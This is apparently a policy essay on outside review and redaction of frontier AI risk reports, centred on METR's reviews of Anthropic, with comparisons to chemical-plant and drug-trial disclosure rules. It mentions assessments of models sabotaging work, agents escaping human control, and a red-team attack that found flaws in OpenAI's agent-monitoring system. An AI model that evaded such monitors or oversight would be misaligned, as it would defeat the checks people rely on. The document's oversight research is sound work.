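Anthropic first tried outside review of a confidential version in October 2025, with METR as the reviewer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. It also obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times. METR (2025) agreed with the conclusion and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had brought some points to light and sped up changes in Anthropic's practices.

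Repeated revisions make it hard for readers to know what a reviewer first thought. So when METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it published two versions of its review, one covering the report Anthropic released on 11 February and one covering a revised draft, with an appendix explaining the differences. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) lists the confidential material METR used, which included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

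METR (2026) was more critical in May, saying that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was little danger of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR again published two versions of its review, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the right to veto makes every published review weaker evidence, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed.

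METR reviewed the second section, on automated research, with access to the private report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This review also revealed a difference in wording that redaction marks would not have shown. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators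 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the company thought it might be to a factor of two.

### When the reviewer can't show its evidence

Also on 5 November, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

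Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

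Partway through METR's review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so readers learned only that Anthropic had dropped the check.

Anthropic did not pay METR for the study but gave it free tokens (units of model use), which METR spent mostly on analysing data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

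### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic has more freedom to redact these reports than SB 53 gives it for its legally required documents. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

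In a full external review, the reviewer sees nearly everything. Anthropic may hold back only what the law prohibits it from sharing, or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It says it would not withhold something merely because it was sensitive or might leak. The company asks for public comments within 30 days, which should cover the report's reasoning and any disagreements. On redactions, the reviewer addresses:

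- what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons are convincing
- whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against society's interest in transparency
- whether any hidden passage matters to a disagreement between the reviewer and the company

The balancing question resembles the test that companies accepted in Seoul, but someone other than the company now answers it. The last question is probably the most useful to readers, because they can learn from the answer whether the public text is enough to settle a dispute.

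However, Anthropic must arrange this review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if outsiders could not meaningfully assess its conclusions from the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of AI's contribution.

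In its November study of this quantity, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. If Anthropic disagrees, it can keep treating external review as voluntary, even for a heavily redacted report.

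Two internal checks limit this discretion. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. Anthropic must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces a closer arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer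 data, confidential legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The November study began in August and gave Anthropic a much wider right to redact, so these narrower terms still seem untested.

### Reviews at other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR test internal models and examine confidential evidence about whether AI agents could escape human control inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR (2026), the companies then decided which confidential evidence it could publish but had no editorial control over the public report.

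METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers could not tell how much else was redacted.

A list of what was left out can help with that problem. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed the kinds of material missing from the public report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

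Reading a confidential document does not show whether a company does what it wrote there. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Testing is a better check on practice. In October 2026 METR published the results of a test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which a reader of OpenAI's framework would have had little chance of noticing.

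### What the laws require

The EU Code of Practice generally requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. A Model Report must include those evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality permits, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A signatory that used no outside evaluator must explain why. These evaluators test models, however, and the Code does not require anyone outside the company and the AI Office to read the full framework or to comment on what a public summary leaves out.

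SB 53 and the RAISE Act require even less, since a developer can comply by reporting that no third party helped assess a model.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside reader, through annual audits that begin in 2028. Those auditors will mainly judge whether a company has complied with the law, whereas METR asked whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. No company has yet had to undergo one of these audits, so there is no evidence of how much the reports will reveal after developers redact them. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its own system for evaluating AI.

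### Chemical plants and drug trials

Two older systems for dividing safety documents depend less on the company's choice of reader.

In the United States, nearly 12,000 plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency. The plan covers past accidents, prevention and emergency response. It also estimates how far a toxic cloud could spread in the worst case and how many people live within reach. Congress restricted access to those estimates in 1999 because it feared terrorists would use an online database to choose targets.

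Anyone can still read the restricted part in a federal reading room after showing identification. Visitors can take notes but can't make copies. They can look up ten plants a month, plus any plant whose worst case could affect their home or workplace. Emergency officials can get the information for their work.

A 2006 survey by the Center for American Progress identified 284 facilities that had reduced the danger to their neighbours, for example by switching to safer chemicals. Companies had several reasons, including new rules and fear of terrorism, so the survey does not show that the reading rooms caused these changes.

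The limit of ten plants a month makes it tedious to compile a national list of targets. A similar limit would not protect AI frameworks, because so few companies need a framework that a visitor could read most of them in a month. They could also memorise the rule that a biological-weapons filter uses. A reading room would be better suited to thresholds and testing schedules, but the case for hiding those is weak. It is also unclear who would get priority, because an AI model has no equivalent of a chemical plant's neighbours and can affect people anywhere.

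The European Medicines Agency's policy on clinical trial reports is a closer match for disputes over trade secrets. A company that applies to sell a drug submits a redacted copy of its reports and explains why it considers each redacted passage commercially confidential. The agency accepts or rejects each redaction and then publishes the reports. A company that still objects can go to court.

In the first year of publication, which began in October 2016, the agency accepted only 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. Commercial redactions remained on about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages published. AI developers might not overclaim as much, but this is a good reason not to assume that a company is right about what is confidential.

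The European Medicines Agency's system for publishing clinical trial reports needs a lot of staff time. The agency suspended most publication in late 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and did not resume it until September 2023. The agency also has advantages that the AI Office lacks. Drug companies need its approval to sell their products, and the reports follow a standard format and cover finished trials. An AI safety framework can change several times a year, and the secrets in it may be dangerous as well as valuable.

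| Arrangement | Who reads the full text | Who chooses the reader | Who decides what to redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's full external review | An outside reviewer and at least 200 employees | Anthropic, with its trustees' approval | Anthropic, though the reviewer can criticise it |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | A private auditor | The developer | The developer, on five legal grounds |
| US chemical plant plans | Federal and emergency officials, and the public in reading rooms | The law | Congress, which specified the restricted part |
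| European drug trial reports | The European Medicines Agency | The law | The agency, subject to the courts |

### Weaknesses of the model

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of them. It has also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

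METR's record is fairly good evidence against the charge that it will say whatever Anthropic wants. It publicly disagreed with the company in May and again in November. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But this independence doesn't give METR authority over Anthropic. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but banks, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss their examiners.

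Confidentiality is a harder problem, because outsiders can't check a judgement based on evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. An auditor normally checks standard claims against settled methods, and neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November study but accepts them as a condition of getting it, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest. That seems reasonable for a single study, but as a permanent arrangement it would leave other scientists unable to find the reviewer's mistakes.

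Every additional reader is also another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and the few researchers who work with an unreleased model refer to it only by a codename (METR, 2026).

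There are also too few people who can do this work. Reviewing ten developers at once would take about 25 people at the November study's staffing level. They would need to understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Anthropic's rules exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone there. The same specialists are in demand elsewhere; METR, for example, also assists the AI Office. Anthropic has begun working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which should help. The Code lets a signatory go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified.

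Finally, a reviewer that disagrees with a company does not always have to say so publicly. Anthropic will "ask" its reviewers to publish their findings, but it does not promise that a report will appear. In METR's four-company pilot, a developer could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. The company and the reviewer could easily address this by announcing each review when it begins, along with its terms and expected date. Journalists and legislators could then ask them about any report that failed to appear.
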